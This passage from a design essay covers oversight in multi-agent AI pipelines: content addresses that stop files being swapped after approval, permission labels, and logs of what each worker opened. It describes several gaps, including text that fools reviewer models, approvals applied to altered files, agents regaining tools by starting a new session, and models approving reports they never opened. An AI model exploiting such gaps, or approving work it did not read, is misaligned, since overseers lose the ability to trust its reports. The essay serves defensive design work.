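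The coordinator could also ask a reader "Did all the tests pass?" and accept only yes or no. That limits how much a bad report can influence the coordinator, but when the answer alone decides an approval, a text that fools the reader still gets approved. Asking five readers helps with random mistakes, but not if the same sentence fools all five.

### Making sure the file is still the same

Even after a careful review, an approval can be applied to text the reviewer never read. Suppose the reviewer reads and approves report.md at 10:00, the author changes it at 10:05, and the coordinator publishes it at 10:10. The coordinator can't detect the change from the path, because the path stays the same when the file's contents change.

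A content address prevents this. A program computes it from the text, using a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. If the author changes one comma, the code is completely different. The reviewer approves the code instead of the path, and the coordinator recomputes it before publishing. Patchwork's store similarly gives identical texts the same address, although Ought did this to recognise duplicates.

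A content address guarantees only the text of the file itself. If a report refers to results.csv by an ordinary path, somebody can replace the results without changing the report's address, so the references inside the report have to be content addresses too. Christiano's immutable messages have this property at every level of nesting. A content address also keeps leading to the original text after the author fixes a mistake, so somebody has to send out the new address.

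### Rights that depend on what a worker has opened

Labels like those in FIDES can also control who receives a result. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla may read a salary file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a customer file. A summary based on both may go only to Ben and Carla, because only they may read both files. Whether the summary can be trusted depends on everyone who may change either file. If the same lists controlled editing, any of the four people could have influenced it. Each file a worker opens can therefore make the worker's results harder to share and to trust, which is another reason to leave files closed.

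Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers the data the agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent reads a private message and then books a doctor's appointment because of it, anyone who sees the booking can guess something about the message.

A worker can also regain lost rights by starting a new session. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models an agent's context as the list of untrusted items it has read in the current session. In a new session that list is empty, so the monitoring program can give the agent its tools back.

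### Recording what each worker opened

None of these measures shows whether anybody read the report. For that, somebody has to be able to look up what each worker opened.

Ought wanted to let workers inspect the tree they were part of. In its taxonomy, a worker types "Reflect" to get a pointer to the record of the whole computation, then asks other workers about it. One of Ought's sample questions is whether any step searched through more than a million possibilities. Someone who shares Christiano's worry about dangerous searches would want this kind of check.

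Patchwork offered only part of this. A worker could open a finished workspace and see the question, the notes, the subquestions and a link to the previous version. But the workspace didn't list the pointers that the previous worker had unlocked, because the program kept that list with the context on that worker's screen. A worker who read the whole novel before replying could therefore leave the same record as one who guessed. Ought wrote that full inspection would probably require storing the history of contexts behind its own pointer, so that workers could open it like any other text.

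In April 2019, rmoehn's *Factored Cognition with Reflection* announced Jursey, a question-answering program with complete inspection, including going back to earlier states. It took one person less than a month of work, but it worked badly with decision reuse. The cause is probably the same as with visible budgets, since a history on screen also differs from one run to the next. The developer thought this could be fixed, but expected the fix to complicate both the program and the screen, and judged the feature too minor to be worth the effort.

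Language-model agents usually open a file by calling a tool, so their logs already contain most of this history. The water-chemistry study could count the runs in which a model never opened the simulator's report. With these logs, a program could reject any approval unless the approver had opened that exact content address. But the log records only that the text entered the model's context, not whether the model took in the line about the missing library. And if a script opens the file and prints only its first line, the log still records an opening, although the rest never entered a model's context.
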